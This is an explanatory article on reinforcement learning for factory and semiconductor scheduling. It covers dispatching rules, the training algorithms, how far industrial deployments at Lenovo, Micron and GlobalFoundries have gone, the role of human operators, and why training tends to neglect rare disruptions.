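# Reinforcement learning for production scheduling: behaviour under rare events and the role of human operators

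## How reinforcement learning schedules production

Production scheduling means deciding which job runs on which machine, and when. The usual aims are to finish orders by their due dates, keep expensive machines busy and shorten the time that material spends in the building. Planners have long relied on a mixture of timetables, simple priority formulas and their own judgement. Reinforcement learning is a newer approach in which a program learns by trial and error, gradually favouring decisions that earn a higher numerical score, called the reward. *Reinforcement learning for autonomous production planning and control* (Mayerhoff and Schmidt, 2026) reviews 196 publications on the approach from 2018 to 2024. Most of the applications it found concern control of the shop floor, and only 14% concern planning.

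Training produces a policy, a function that turns the observed state of the factory into a scheduling decision. A learned scheduler is a system whose decisions come wholly or partly from such a policy. Nearly all training takes place in simulated factories, where severe disruptions are rare or absent, so it is hard to be confident that the policy will schedule well when a key machine fails for a week. This could also explain why factories keep operators, meaning anyone on the shop floor or in the planning office who can accept, change or stop the scheduler's decisions. Whether it does depends largely on which decisions the policy can make and what its training rewarded.

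### Job shops and stale plans

The textbook model of production scheduling is the job shop. Each of *n* jobs must visit each of *m* machines once, and different jobs may visit them in different orders. In a flexible job shop, a step can run on any of several parallel machines, so the scheduler must choose the machine as well as the order. In a re-entrant flow, a job returns to the same machine several times.

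In semiconductor plants, or fabs, photolithography prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers. This step recurs for each layer of the chip, so wafers at quite different stages of completion compete for the same machine (Zhang, Kabak and colleagues, 2023, *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Improved Photolithography Schedules*).

The number of possible timetables grows very quickly with the number of jobs and machines. With *n* jobs on *m* machines there are up to (*n*!)^*m* ways to order the queues, which is 36 for three jobs on two machines and about 4 × 10^65 for ten jobs on ten. Even the basic job-shop problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the case gets bigger. Solvers can be slow on small problems too. In a 2020 article in *ERCIM News*, Samsonov, Behery and Lakemeyer compared two established solvers with a reinforcement learning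 agent on weekly plans for foil extrusion. For fifteen orders on three machines, the solvers took 54 and 57 minutes, and the agent took under 2.3 minutes. Across the scenarios they tried, however, the solvers' plans came 1.13% to 10% closer to the optimum.

Exact methods still show some promise at scale. In *Industrial-size job shop scheduling with constraint programming*, Da Col and Teppan (2022) tested two modern solvers on problems of up to a million operations and a thousand machines, and they report that such software had improved dramatically over the past decade. In *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025), a team led from the chipmaker Infineon, object that those test problems omit constraints found in real fabs, such as processes that only some machines in a group may run. Their more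 serious objection is that even if a solver returned a good plan for a realistic fab within a few hours, the plan would be out of date after some minutes, because processing and transport times vary and machines break down. *Using ML For Improved Fab Scheduling*, an article in the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering, similarly reports that control systems keep adjusting the length of individual steps and that nobody can accurately forecast one wafer's route or total time in the plant.

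### Dispatching rules, and a breakdown that reverses them

The common response is to give up the full timetable. Scheduling, in the strict sense, means drawing up a timetable in advance. Dispatching means choosing the next job at the moment a machine becomes free, without projecting the sequence any further. Most fabs dispatch by rule, that is, by a fixed formula that ranks the waiting jobs. Five rules come up again and again:

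- First in, first out (FIFO): run the job that has waited longest.
- Earliest due date (EDD): run the job with the nearest due date.
- Shortest processing time (SPT): run the job whose next step is shortest.
- Shortest remaining processing time (SRPT): run the job with the least work left over all its remaining steps.
- Critical ratio (CR): divide the time left until the due date by the processing time still to come, and run the job with the smallest result.

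If a job's critical ratio, as defined in University of Kentucky course notes, is below 1, the job will be late even if it never waits again.

A small invented example shows how much the choice of rule can depend on events. Three jobs go through machine 1 and then machine 2. All three are waiting at hour 0.

| Job | Hours on machine 1 | Hours on machine 2 | Due at hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 7 |
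| B | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 12 |

EDD runs the jobs in the order A, B, C, and SPT runs them in the order B, C, A. A job's tardiness is how long after its due date it finishes, or zero if it is on time. Now suppose machine 1 fails just before the first job starts and comes back at hour 4.

| Rule | Finish times of A, B, C | Total tardiness | Finish times with the breakdown | Total tardiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
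| EDD | 7, 9, 12 | 0 | 11, 13, 16 | 12 |
| SPT | 12, 3, 6 | 5 | 16, 7, 10 | 9 |

On a normal day, earliest due date (EDD) finishes every job on time, while shortest processing time (SPT) makes job A five hours late. After the breakdown, EDD makes every job four hours late, while SPT delivers A late and the other two on time. SPT becomes the better rule once the repair takes longer than two and a half hours. Critical ratio does no better than EDD because it also puts A first. At hour 4, A has seven hours of work left and is due in three, so its ratio is the lowest even though it can no longer finish on time.

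The attraction of a policy over a fixed rule is that it can respond to events. A scheduler that recognised at hour 4 that a job could no longer finish on time would switch rules and save three hours of tardiness. If the machine instead fails at hour 1, after the first job has started and must stay on the machine, total tardiness is still 12 hours under EDD and 9 under the other rule, but it is too late to switch. The scheduler would have had to choose the other rule at hour 0, before anyone knew about the breakdown. Of these two rules, EDD was still the better choice at that point unless the probability of a four-hour breakdown was above five in eight.

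No single rule is consistently best in simulations of whole plants either. In the Minifab, a model with five machines, Stöckermann and colleagues found that SRPT gave the lowest tardiness of the five rules. In SMT2020, a public model with more than a thousand machines, where the rules only break ties left after urgent lots and machine set-ups are considered, SRPT produced over thirty times the tardiness of critical ratio. *Learning in the Tropics* (2026), which trains policies on small repetitive job shops, reports that EDD did three to four times worse than plain FIFO in shops with three jobs and three machines, perhaps because keeping machines busy matters more there than urgency. Factories respond by tuning their rules. Infineon's engineers maintain separate combinations for different equipment groups, and Stöckermann and colleagues call these the hardest to beat of their baselines, the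 existing methods with which they compare a learned scheduler.

### State, action, reward

Reinforcement learning needs the problem in a particular form. The state is a description of the factory at the moment of decision: the queues, the due dates, which machines are up. The action is the decision itself. The reward is a number that arrives afterwards, for instance the negative of the tardiness that has built up since the last decision. Training aims at the largest total reward over time, usually with a discount for rewards that come late:

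$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}$$

Here *r* is the reward after each decision, *T* is the number of decisions, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that comes a hundred decisions later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward that comes a thousand decisions later counts for almost nothing.

In a factory, the policy's steps are decisions rather than hours. A job shop has a decision to make only when a machine is free and a job is waiting for it. If the policy acted at fixed times, it would usually have no choice to make, and a machine that became free between those times would stand idle until the next one. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses events to trigger decisions in a fab model that draws on industrial data.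 A busier plant makes more decisions per day, so the discount reduces the weight of future rewards faster. In the Infineon team's experiments, one to two days of photolithography required 16 decisions in the Minifab and over 3,000 in SMT2020.

A second difficulty is that events overlap. A lot (a batch of wafers that travels together) may occupy a machine for hours, while the policy makes many decisions about other machines. The state at the next decision therefore holds little information about whether the previous decision was good. This is the credit assignment problem. Raising γ towards 1 gives distant rewards more weight, but Yeganeh and colleagues note that it also makes learning harder and less stable. They consider the long-run average reward arguably a more natural goal for a plant that never stops, but use the discounted form mainly because standard algorithms are designed for it.

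### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a photolithography machine has just finished a lot. The program first collects the lots waiting at that work centre and removes those the machine is unable or not allowed to process. This filter is called an action mask. The program then describes each remaining lot by a set of features, which in the Infineon team's version include the time to the due date, the waiting time so far, the expected processing and set-up times, and the number of other machines that could do the work.

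A neural network turns each list into a score. Theirs mixes information about the whole queue into the description of every lot, so that a lot's score depends on its rivals, and it copes with a queue of any length. The scores then become a choice. One option is simply to take the highest. The other, useful in training because it tries alternatives, is to draw at random with probabilities that favour high scores:

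$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_i/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\eta}}$$

where *z* is a lot's score and η (eta) sets how adventurous the choice is. Three lots with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9% when η is 1. At η = 0.5 the favourite's share rises to 87%.

The lot goes onto the machine, and a simulator works out what follows. It jumps from event to event, finishing steps, moving lots and drawing breakdowns at random from a distribution that its builders supply. The program then receives a reward. Yeganeh and colleagues combine an immediate reward, which penalises long processing and idle time, with a delayed one that tracks wafer movements and machine use across the whole fab. The program stores the state, the choice, the reward and the resulting state as one record, and uses batches of these records to adjust the network. One training set used by Yeganeh and colleagues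 held about seven million records.

Scheduling agents do their early learning in a simulator rather than on a live production line. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Simulation Based Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Lot Dispatching Rules*, written at the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, give two reasons: an immature algorithm could jeopardise production, and abnormal incidents are too rare in a real fab to give it enough chance to learn from them. Zhang and colleagues add that a plant will not follow an agent until the agent has been validated, which cannot happen until it has learned. A simulator removes these obstacles and can in principle produce as many breakdowns as training needs, but only the kinds that someone has built into it.

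### Learning from each decision, or from the whole run

The two main training methods differ in what they judge. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, learns from individual decisions. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced it, and Mayerhoff and Schmidt count it as the most common algorithm in their review, with 60 applications against 57 for deep Q-networks, which learn a value for each possible choice. PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well things normally go from a given state. The advantage of a decision, written Â, is how much better it turned out than that estimate. Training then maximises

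$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right]$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters, ρ is the new probability of the decision divided by the old one, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Say the policy picked job B with probability 0.25 and the result beat expectations. The update raises that probability, but beyond 0.30 the formula gives no further credit, so one lucky outcome cannot drag the policy far. If instead a change would make matters worse, the formula counts the damage in full. The restraint is not a refinement one can leave out: on seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored the clipped version at 0.82 and the same method without clipping or any other penalty at −0.39, on a scale where random behaviour earns 0.

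Evolution strategies ignore the individual decisions. In the form that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the program makes *n* copies of the network and adds a little random noise ε_i to the parameters of each. Every copy runs a complete simulation, perhaps several weeks of factory time, and comes back with a single score F_i. The parameters then move towards the noise that scored well:

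$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

with α for the size of the step and σ for the size of the noise. (The ε here is random noise, unrelated to the clipping limit in PPO.) No critic is necessary, and nobody has to work out which of ten thousand dispatching decisions caused a late order.

Salimans and colleagues show why that helps in long runs. When a method learns from single decisions, the statistical noise in its estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of decisions, unless discounting or a critic reduces it, and both of those can bias the result. The noise in evolution strategies does not depend on the length of the run, but on most Atari games the method needed three to ten times as much data as a standard competitor to reach the same level. For fabs the extra data looks worthwhile, and the Infineon team found that evolution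 strategies coped with factory-sized models where PPO did not.

The way training scores failures is relevant to disruptions. Salimans and colleagues replace each network copy's score with its rank within the batch, to keep outliers from dominating. A copy that fails catastrophically therefore counts only as the worst in its batch, however bad the failure was. The variant at Infineon averages only the most promising copies, which has much the same effect.

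### What the policy gets to choose

So far, each action has been the direct choice of a job. This is the most direct arrangement and, narrowly, the most common. Among 91 dispatching applications that select jobs, Mayerhoff and Schmidt counted 43 in which the policy picks straight from the queue and 39 in which it works through rules. Direct choice gives the finest control, but the list of possible actions changes with every queue and can run to thousands of candidates in a large fab.

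In the rule-based arrangement, the policy chooses a dispatching rule, which then selects the job. Zhang and colleagues gave their agent fifteen rules, including FIFO, SPT, and rules that favour wafers on their first or last visits to photolithography. The number of rules is fixed, so most standard algorithms work without modification, and factory staff already know the rules. Each decision is one that a familiar rule would have made, which limits how strange the behaviour can get, though switching badly between rules can still do worse than keeping any one of them throughout. In the two-machine example, such a policy would only need to learn to switch from EDD to SPT once too much time has passed.

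A policy can also leave the rule in place and adjust its settings. Many fabs rank lots by a weighted sum of factors such as waiting time, due date and set-up time, and engineers maintain the weights by hand. FIFO is the special case with all the weight on waiting time. In *Learning in the Tropics*, training produced much the same mixture every time: a strong preference for operations that can start early, a weaker one for jobs with much work remaining, and a mild one for short operations. No rule in common use has that mixture, but a person can see what the policy favours by reading the weights.

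Norman, Dawadi and Yedidsion (2024), in *Yield Improvement Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dispatch Rule Tuning*, train a policy to tune a single number, T, in a dispatch rule. Some machines spoil slightly fewer wafers than others, so holding a lot back until one of them is free can improve yield. The rule lets a lot start on a machine that spoils more only when the lot's due date is less than T away. Staff would typically reset T about once a week, while the policy resets it every 30 simulated minutes. This is one of the few designs that act at fixed intervals.

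Settings that engineers can read may still not be sensible. At SK Hynix, Jung and colleagues found that their algorithm mostly adjusted the weights as a human engineer would. Occasionally it put a heavy weight on a factor that seemed to the engineers unrelated to the goal, and they could not find out why. They also had to retrain it whenever the simulation data changed, for example when the fab installed a new machine.

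## What counts as deployment, and how far it has gone

Companies and researchers use the word "deployment" for at least four arrangements, and the policy has much more control in some than in others.

- Plan for release: the policy produces a schedule, and people check it, change it if they want to, and release it to the shop floor.
- Tuning or advice: the factory keeps its dispatching system, and the policy recommends decisions to it or adjusts its settings.
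- Shadow mode: the policy runs on live data, but the program only records its decisions and nobody carries them out.
- Direct control: the policy's decisions take effect on a live line without anyone's approval.

A person is in the loop if they approve decisions before they take effect, and on the loop if they watch and can intervene. A planner who releases a plan is in the loop, while under direct control people are at most on the loop. With tuning, engineers are in the loop if they approve each new setting, but not if the settings change automatically.

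The difference matters most when something breaks. In the two-machine example, a four-hour breakdown made SPT a better rule than EDD. A planner who had released an EDD timetable would see that it was out of date and ask for another. A policy in direct control would choose the next job as soon as a machine came free, whether or not its training had included a similar breakdown. In shadow mode the policy could do no harm, but engineers would learn less about how well it works. Once the factory had run job A where the policy would have run job B, the queues would differ from those the policy would have created, and engineers would need a simulator to estimate what would have followed.

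### 196 studies and no live line

Mayerhoff and Schmidt sorted the 196 publications in their review into four levels of maturity by where each policy was trained and tested.

| Level | Training and testing | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulation with synthetic data | about 87% |
| 2 | Simulation with real industrial data | about 10% |
| 3 | Simulation combined with a physical testbed | about 3% |
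| 4 | Full industrial implementation | none |

The 3% comes to about six papers, in which policies trained in simulation sent instructions to real industrial hardware, such as robots and transport vehicles. The policies had to respond in under a second where the hardware's timing required it. Level 4, the strictest form of direct control, requires a policy to control a live production system autonomously over a sustained period with continuous feedback.

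Few policies have left the simulator, and poor performance does not seem to be the main reason. In one of the reviewed studies, the policy's decisions cost 5% less in total than the historical decisions of experienced planners. Mayerhoff and Schmidt put more weight on the environment in which policies learn and on the plants themselves. Production data sit in several systems that describe events differently, ownership and security rules restrict access to the data, and each site needs its own interfaces. They also think manufacturers need evidence that a policy behaves predictably under rare events before they hand over control, which makes rare events one of several obstacles to deployment.

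The finding also covers only the papers that Mayerhoff and Schmidt found, not every factory. Their search combined "reinforcement learning" with six phrases: "production" or "manufacturing" followed by "management", "planning" or "control". Neither "scheduling" nor "dispatching" was a search term, so the search could miss a paper on lot dispatching if its title, keywords and abstract contained none of the six phrases. Mayerhoff and Schmidt found 30 of their 196 papers only by following citations, and they accept that they may have missed others.

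They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers in English, published from 2018 to 2024, with a concrete case study and enough detail about the implementation. That leaves out the past two years, factories that keep their schedulers secret, and vendors that publish only marketing material. Publication bias, which they also list as a limitation, probably doesn't explain why the top level is empty, because journals prefer positive results and a policy that ran a factory for a year would be a very positive one. If such factories exist, commercial secrecy seems a more likely explanation.

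The scale has no level for a live factory where people approve the policy's plans or where the policy only tunes a rule. Such a factory is well beyond a testbed but does not reach Level 4.

### Who releases the plan at Lenovo's laptop plant

Lenovo's largest laptop factory, LCFC in the Chinese city of Hefei, appears to fall into that gap. *Lenovo Schedules Laptop Manufacturing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that a learned scheduler replaced the factory's manual system and now schedules all 43 assembly lines. The whole scheduling process went from six hours to 30 minutes, the backlog of production orders fell by 20%, and the fulfilment rate improved by 23%.

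The scale helps to explain why planners needed six hours. INFORMS's *Reinforcement Learning Greatly Improves Production Efficiency in Large Manufacturing Plants*, a summary from the professional society that published the paper, reports that each run covers more than 6,000 orders for over 200,000 laptops, or about 140 orders per line, and that each laptop model can go to only some of the lines. The policy is an encoder-decoder network, which condenses the problem into lists of numbers and then turns those into a schedule. An action mask keeps training from wasting time on schedules the plant cannot run.

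These are the company's own figures, and other changes at the plant could account for part of the improvement. Liang and colleagues also attribute extra revenue of $1.91 billion in 2019 and $2.69 billion in 2020 to the work. The same caution applies to those figures, since the pandemic raised demand for laptops in 2020.

Lenovo has also published different figures in a company announcement, *Smart Production Planning System recognized as finalist*, which puts the new planning time at 90 seconds and the rise in fulfilment at 20%. King (2021) repeated those figures that March in *Lenovo Puts AI to Work on Production Planning*. Lenovo does not explain the difference between the two planning times. Both could be right if 90 seconds is the computing time alone and most of the 30 minutes goes on preparing the data and on people checking and adjusting the result.

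The planning team appears to release the plan, although none of the evidence is conclusive. INFORMS describes a team that takes in batches of orders twice a day and makes the schedules, and lists reducing that team's workload among the project's aims. According to Lenovo, users set the priority of each manufacturing segment's goals and can adjust the plan in real time, for instance to fit in a large urgent order. Lenovo addresses release most directly on a product page for a commercial scheduling system, where the workflow ends with adjusting the schedule and releasing it with one click. That page mentions neither LCFC nor reinforcement learning, so it shows Lenovo's general approach to releasing plans and is only indirect evidence of what happens in Hefei.

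If this reading is right, LCFC has a learned scheduler in daily industrial use but does not contradict the review, because the policy there produces plans for release, while Level 4 means autonomous control with continuous feedback. The review is incomplete, though, since its reference list omits the Lenovo paper, which appeared in an English-language journal in 2022. The search terms cannot explain the omission, because the paper's abstract contains both "reinforcement learning" and "production management". Mayerhoff and Schmidt may have judged that the paper gave too little detail about the implementation, or their three databases may not have returned it.

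### Tuning a live dispatching system at Micron

A harder case for the review is *Supporting Fab Operations Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sood, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), which presents results from live use in the fabs of the memory-chip maker Micron. Seven of the nine people who wrote it work for minds.ai, the software company that built the system, and the other two work for Micron, so these count as a vendor's figures even though they appeared at an academic conference.

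The fabs already ranked lots by a weighted sum, but with hundreds of machines, engineers could not give each one its own weights and keep them up to date. The learned system sets the weights according to the work waiting at each machine. Engineers still decide how the reward balances goals such as high throughput and short cycle times. In the application Sood and colleagues report, the reward favoured moving more wafers through the bottleneck machines, as long as the number of lots exceeding their waiting-time limits did not rise.

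The system became autonomous in stages. It first ran in shadow mode, suggesting changes and predicting their results. Engineers then decided shift by shift whether to follow its recommendations. Eventually, Sood and colleagues write, "the agent runs autonomously". The policy then changes the settings of a live factory without approval, with people on the loop.

Whether this counts as direct control depends on what the policy is taken to control. The rule still picks every lot, and the policy adjusts its actions only twice a day, once per shift. Sood and colleagues do not report how long the system has run by itself, so it is unclear whether it meets the review's requirement of sustained operation. Still, the system comes closer to Level 4 than anything Mayerhoff and Schmidt found. Their search would have missed the paper because its abstract contains none of the six search phrases.

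Sood and colleagues chart the percentage gain in wafers processed at the bottleneck for each shift, but a zero can mean either that nothing improved or that the effect was negative, in which case the settings return to the engineers' defaults. A reader therefore cannot tell how many shifts would have gone badly, or how badly, which makes it hard to assess their conclusion that the system has "virtually no downsides". The training data covered nearly two months, with the last two weeks kept for evaluation. An event that happens twice a year on average has only about a 7% chance of occurring in any given two weeks, so the evaluation probably included few such events, if any.

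Sood and colleagues want machine learning to take over routine tasks so that engineers can concentrate on rare events, which they do not expect the policy to handle alone. Mayerhoff and Schmidt, by contrast, see the best near-term business case in narrow tasks with many disturbances, where conventional optimisation cannot produce a new answer in time. The two views are compatible if the disturbances are frequent enough to be routine. A policy has far more data to learn from when a machine stops for ten minutes every day than when it stops for a week once in two years.

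### Prediction at GlobalFoundries

The same vendor, minds.ai, supplies software to GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, in what may be another use of a learned scheduler in a live fab. IndustryWeek's *How GlobalFoundries Tames AI For Real Gains* (2026) reports that the software sits on top of the real-time dispatching system that the company has used for over two decades. A pilot on 100 machines at the fab in Malta, New York, raised productivity by 1.5%, and the company then introduced the software at scale in Singapore. The figure comes from an interview with GlobalFoundries' chief manufacturing officer, Pradip Singh, and the article does not explain how the company measured it.

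IndustryWeek dates the Singapore rollout to early January 2025. But the article appeared in February 2026 and presents the software as one of three new tools, so the year may be an error for 2026. Without a second source, the safest claim is that the rollout had begun by February 2026.

The software predicts when a lot will finish and prompts the dispatching system to start moving other lots, so that the next one arrives before the machine runs out of work. This saves a larger share of machine time when processes are short. A machine that loses five minutes every half hour wastes a sixth of its time, but one that loses five minutes after each twelve-hour process wastes less than 1%. The Singapore plant was a good place to try the software because it often switches between recipes, the sets of instructions for processing a wafer.

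None of this requires reinforcement learning. *Processing Time and Machine Availability Prediction in Semiconductor Manufacturing Using Neural Networks* (Korabi, Goossen and colleagues, 2023) describes what is very probably an earlier version of the same software, a neural network that minds.ai developed with GlobalFoundries staff at Malta. It learns from past lots to predict how long a step will take and when a machine will next be available. Across etching, diffusion and deposition, its average error was 43% to 80% lower than that of the existing predictions. For one family of diffusion machines, the error fell from 57 minutes to 11. At the time, GlobalFoundries was still putting the model into use.

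The vendor's catalogue supports this reading. ISES's *minds.ai, Inc*, a company profile on a semiconductor industry group's site, lists the prediction model and the reinforcement learning scheduler as separate products. According to the vendor, the only source for the figure, the prediction model raises the use of bottleneck machines by 3% to 7%. The profile advertises the scheduler as working with "engineer oversight" and "no loss of control". GlobalFoundries may have bought both products, but IndustryWeek's description matches the prediction model, so on that evidence the case should not be counted as a deployment of a learned scheduler.

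Singh says that the software needs no retraining when the plant brings in new products, because it keeps learning from the data. This is much easier for a prediction model than for a scheduling policy. Once a lot is finished, the time it took can be compared with the prediction. But when a policy picks lot A, the data don't show what would have happened if it had picked lot B. After an unusual event, a prediction model can therefore correct itself from observed results, while a policy needs a simulator or more trial and error.

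### From a trained policy to a product

Yedidsion, Norman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Productization of Reinforcement Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that integrating reinforcement learning into a fab takes far more than training one agent for one scenario. Their team at Applied Materials, which sells equipment and software to chipmakers, also developed the policy that tunes the number T in a yield rule.

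Their software collects past and current records from the manufacturing execution system, the program that tracks lots and machines, and uses them to build varied training scenarios in a simulator. Many copies of the simulation run in parallel and update a shared policy. At intervals the software saves a copy of the policy and tests it on scenarios it has not seen, then selects the copy that performs best. A graph neural network, which represents machines and lots as linked points, compresses the state of the fab so that the policy can handle its size. To limit the problem of delayed rewards, the team concentrates on shorter-term tasks, such as keeping lots within their waiting-time limits.

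Operators can create, train and evaluate a model through an interface that requires no knowledge of machine learning. They can also change the reward weights to rebalance the plant's goals when machines are down or the product mix changes. The trained agent passes a release plan to the existing dispatching system, so the fab does not have to replace software its staff already trust.

Two of the requirements concern unfamiliar events. The system should detect distribution shift, meaning a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those it now faces, and retrain if necessary. It should also have fail-safes that prevent catastrophic failures. The minds.ai system at Micron also has automatic triggers for retraining. Retraining suits a lasting change, such as a new product mix. It helps much less when a machine fails for six hours, because the failure may end before the new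 policy is ready, and the fail-safes have to cover the time until then. Yedidsion and colleagues do not describe how their fail-safes work. They also report no performance figures and name no fab that runs the system, so the paper is better evidence of what a supplier thinks customers will demand than of how far deployment has gone.

### Other cases from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has mostly stayed in simulation, even when it models realistic factories. Yeganeh and colleagues tested their event-driven fab controller in high-fidelity simulations of real operating scenarios, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Event Driven RL Targets Long Horizon Fab Control* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026) models a coating process with breakdowns and set-up times that depend on the order of jobs. Its policies matched or beat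 the standard dispatching rules, but it leaves a comparison with human decisions in real production to future work. The chemical industry seems no further ahead, since none of the several papers on chemical production in Mayerhoff and Schmidt's review reached Level 4.

Vendors report much larger gains and give much less detail. The Korean company MakinaRocks says in *Production Scheduling Optimization* that reinforcement learning raised schedule adherence from 19% to 85% in a business that makes around 30,000 products in small batches. Only the vendor reports this gain, and the 19% baseline suggests that the old schedules were barely used, in which case almost any workable plan might have helped a great deal. Lenovo says that an in-house scheduling system cut planning from two hours to two minutes and raised production volumes by 19%. These figures are also the company's own, and they should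 not be added to the results from Hefei because Lenovo's account mentions neither LCFC nor reinforcement learning. In the chip industry, the programme of the trade show SEMICON Taiwan includes a keynote on reinforcement learning agents for "autonomous tuning of fab scheduling parameters", which is the same arrangement as at Micron. The listing does not prove that such agents are in use, but it suggests that interest in tuning goes beyond one customer.

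Many factories are choosing between a learned scheduler and spreadsheets, which are far simpler than a tuned dispatching rule. In Evertiq's *From Excel to AI* (2026), Mira Grünhaupt of the scheduling vendor PAILOT says that many electronics manufacturers still plan with spreadsheets and manual coordination. Grünhaupt attributes this to products and variants that accumulated gradually, and to planning software that was too slow or too rigid for the shop floor. Grünhaupt has a commercial interest in this account, but if it is right, many plants without a learned scheduler have never considered how one would behave in a rare event.

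The clearest recent example of a policy making decisions in a working factory is a very small pilot. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) reports the pilot, which took place in a commercial factory that makes door headers for elevators. The policy assigned workpieces to two parallel lines and coordinated three robot operations. It had learned entirely from past production records, and the team allowed no experimentation during the pilot, to avoid disrupting the shop floor. The policy completed an order of five workpieces in 132.1 seconds, 26% less than the 178.7 seconds the existing rules took. Much of the gain came from sharing the work more evenly, because the existing rules had left one line idle about a third of the time. A simple rule that balanced the lines might have captured part of that gain. A test of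 just over two minutes can show that the connection to the factory works, but it is too short to include even ordinary breakdowns, let alone rare ones.

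## What a rare event is, and why training neglects it

A rare event is a disruption with few or no examples in the training data, however often it happens in real life. A breakdown that stops a plant every month is a rare event for a policy trained on records from a single week without one. A fire would not be a rare event for a policy trained in a simulator that started one every week, even if nobody at the plant could remember a fire.

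Researchers usually add that the event must matter. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, split the behaviour of the environment into two parts:

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\epsilon)\, f(s' \mid s,a) + \epsilon\, g(s' \mid s)$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* the action and *s'* the next state. On an ordinary step, *f* determines the next state, which depends on the action. With a small probability ε, the event occurs and *g* determines the next state regardless of the action. Frank and colleagues count an infrequent event as a rare event only if it also greatly changes the policy's expected total reward.

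By this definition, the same failure can be a rare event for one policy and not for another. One of their examples is a telecommunications network that links ten cities. If the network has no spare links, one failure cuts off some cities, but a network with a second route keeps delivering traffic. Similarly, losing one of six interchangeable machines for a week is an inconvenience, but losing the only machine that can do a step for that long stops every job that needs it.

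Because *g* does not depend on the action, the formula only suits events that the policy does not cause, such as a lightning strike. It does not suit a queue that has grown out of control because of the policy's decisions.

### Six disruptions and where they belong

Three other things are easy to confuse with a rare event. Routine disturbances are frequent and part of the simulator, so training includes many examples of them. A lasting distribution shift is a persistent change in conditions, so new data accumulate and the scheduler can be retrained on them. Events that nobody built into the simulator cannot occur there, however long it runs.

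| Event | Usual category | What would change the category |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour breakdown | Routine disturbance | A simulator in which machines never fail |
| Week-long outage of a bottleneck machine | Rare event | A simulator whose repairs never take that long |
| New product mix | Lasting distribution shift | Training on many different mixes |
| Site power cut | Outside the simulator | Simulated failures that stop all machines at once |
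| Cyberattack that blinds the production system | Outside the simulator | Training with missing or outdated data |
| Faulty sensor | Outside the simulator | Training with wrong readings |

The cyberattack and the faulty sensor differ from the other events because they make the policy's information about the machines unreliable, even when the machines themselves work perfectly. If an attack freezes the production database, the policy may keep dispatching jobs using data that is three hours old. If a sensor reports that a broken machine is running, the action mask will allow the policy to send jobs to it. Both cases usually fall outside the simulator because, as Mayerhoff and Schmidt observe, simulators tend to leave out noise, delays and missing data. A sensor that gives a wrong reading every day would be a routine disturbance if the simulator included the fault, and a sensor that has permanently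 drifted is closer to a lasting shift.

A routine one-hour breakdown can still be a rare event if it happens under an unusual combination of conditions. Aytug, Lawley and colleagues (2003), in *Executing production schedules in the face of uncertainties*, classify disruptions by cause, context and impact, and find that most research ignores context and treats every day as the same. But a problem on the night shift can do more harm than the same problem by day, when more support staff and managers are there to solve it. Suppose a breakdown is serious only when the queue is unusually long, the alternative machine is in maintenance and the technician is away. If each condition holds 5% of the time, independently of the others, all three hold in only one breakdown in 8,000.

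### Too few samples

The simplest reason for neglect is arithmetic. In 10,000 simulated days, an event that comes once in 1,000 days should occur about ten times. One that comes once in 20 years should occur 10,000/7,300 = 1.37 times. If such events arrive independently, the probability that training contains none at all is

$$e^{-1.37} \approx 0.25$$

So a quarter of training runs of that length would produce a policy that had never encountered the event.

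Many training runs are far shorter. Yeganeh and colleagues limited their fab policies to 90 shifts of recorded data and 50 shifts of live simulation, to imitate the conditions of a real deployment. If a shift lasts eight hours, that is about 47 days, and a once-in-1,000-days event has less than a 5% chance of falling within them. Having seven million training records does not raise that chance. A week-long outage can fill thousands of records, but it is still one outage, and the next may hit a different machine with a different queue in front of it.

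Even when the event occurs, its effect on the policy can fade before it happens again. Suppose a policy earns 100 on a normal day and loses 1,000 on the day of the event, which comes once in 1,000 days. Its true average is 98.9 a day. If the program keeps a running estimate of that average and moves it 1% of the way towards each new day's result, the estimate is almost exactly 100 after a long quiet period. The event lowers it to 89, but half of that drop is gone 69 days later. The estimate is too low for about 229 days, then too high until the next event. A smaller adjustment would make the estimate steadier, but it would also slow the learning of everything else.

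Frank and colleagues found the same problem in experiments with temporal-difference learning, a standard method that adjusts its estimate of a state's value after every step. They tested it on small random problems in which an event with a very large reward had a probability of 0.001 per step. They gave it 2,300 steps, enough for a 90% chance of at least one event, for every step they gave a rival method that produces the event more often. Temporal-difference learning still had the larger error.

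In the telecommunications example, each link failed about once in four years, so a network of nine links had a failure roughly every 160 days, or some 22 in each simulated decade. Even with that many failures, the standard estimates varied widely and converged slowly, because the largest penalties were about a hundred times the largest gains. The estimates did reach the right value on longer runs.

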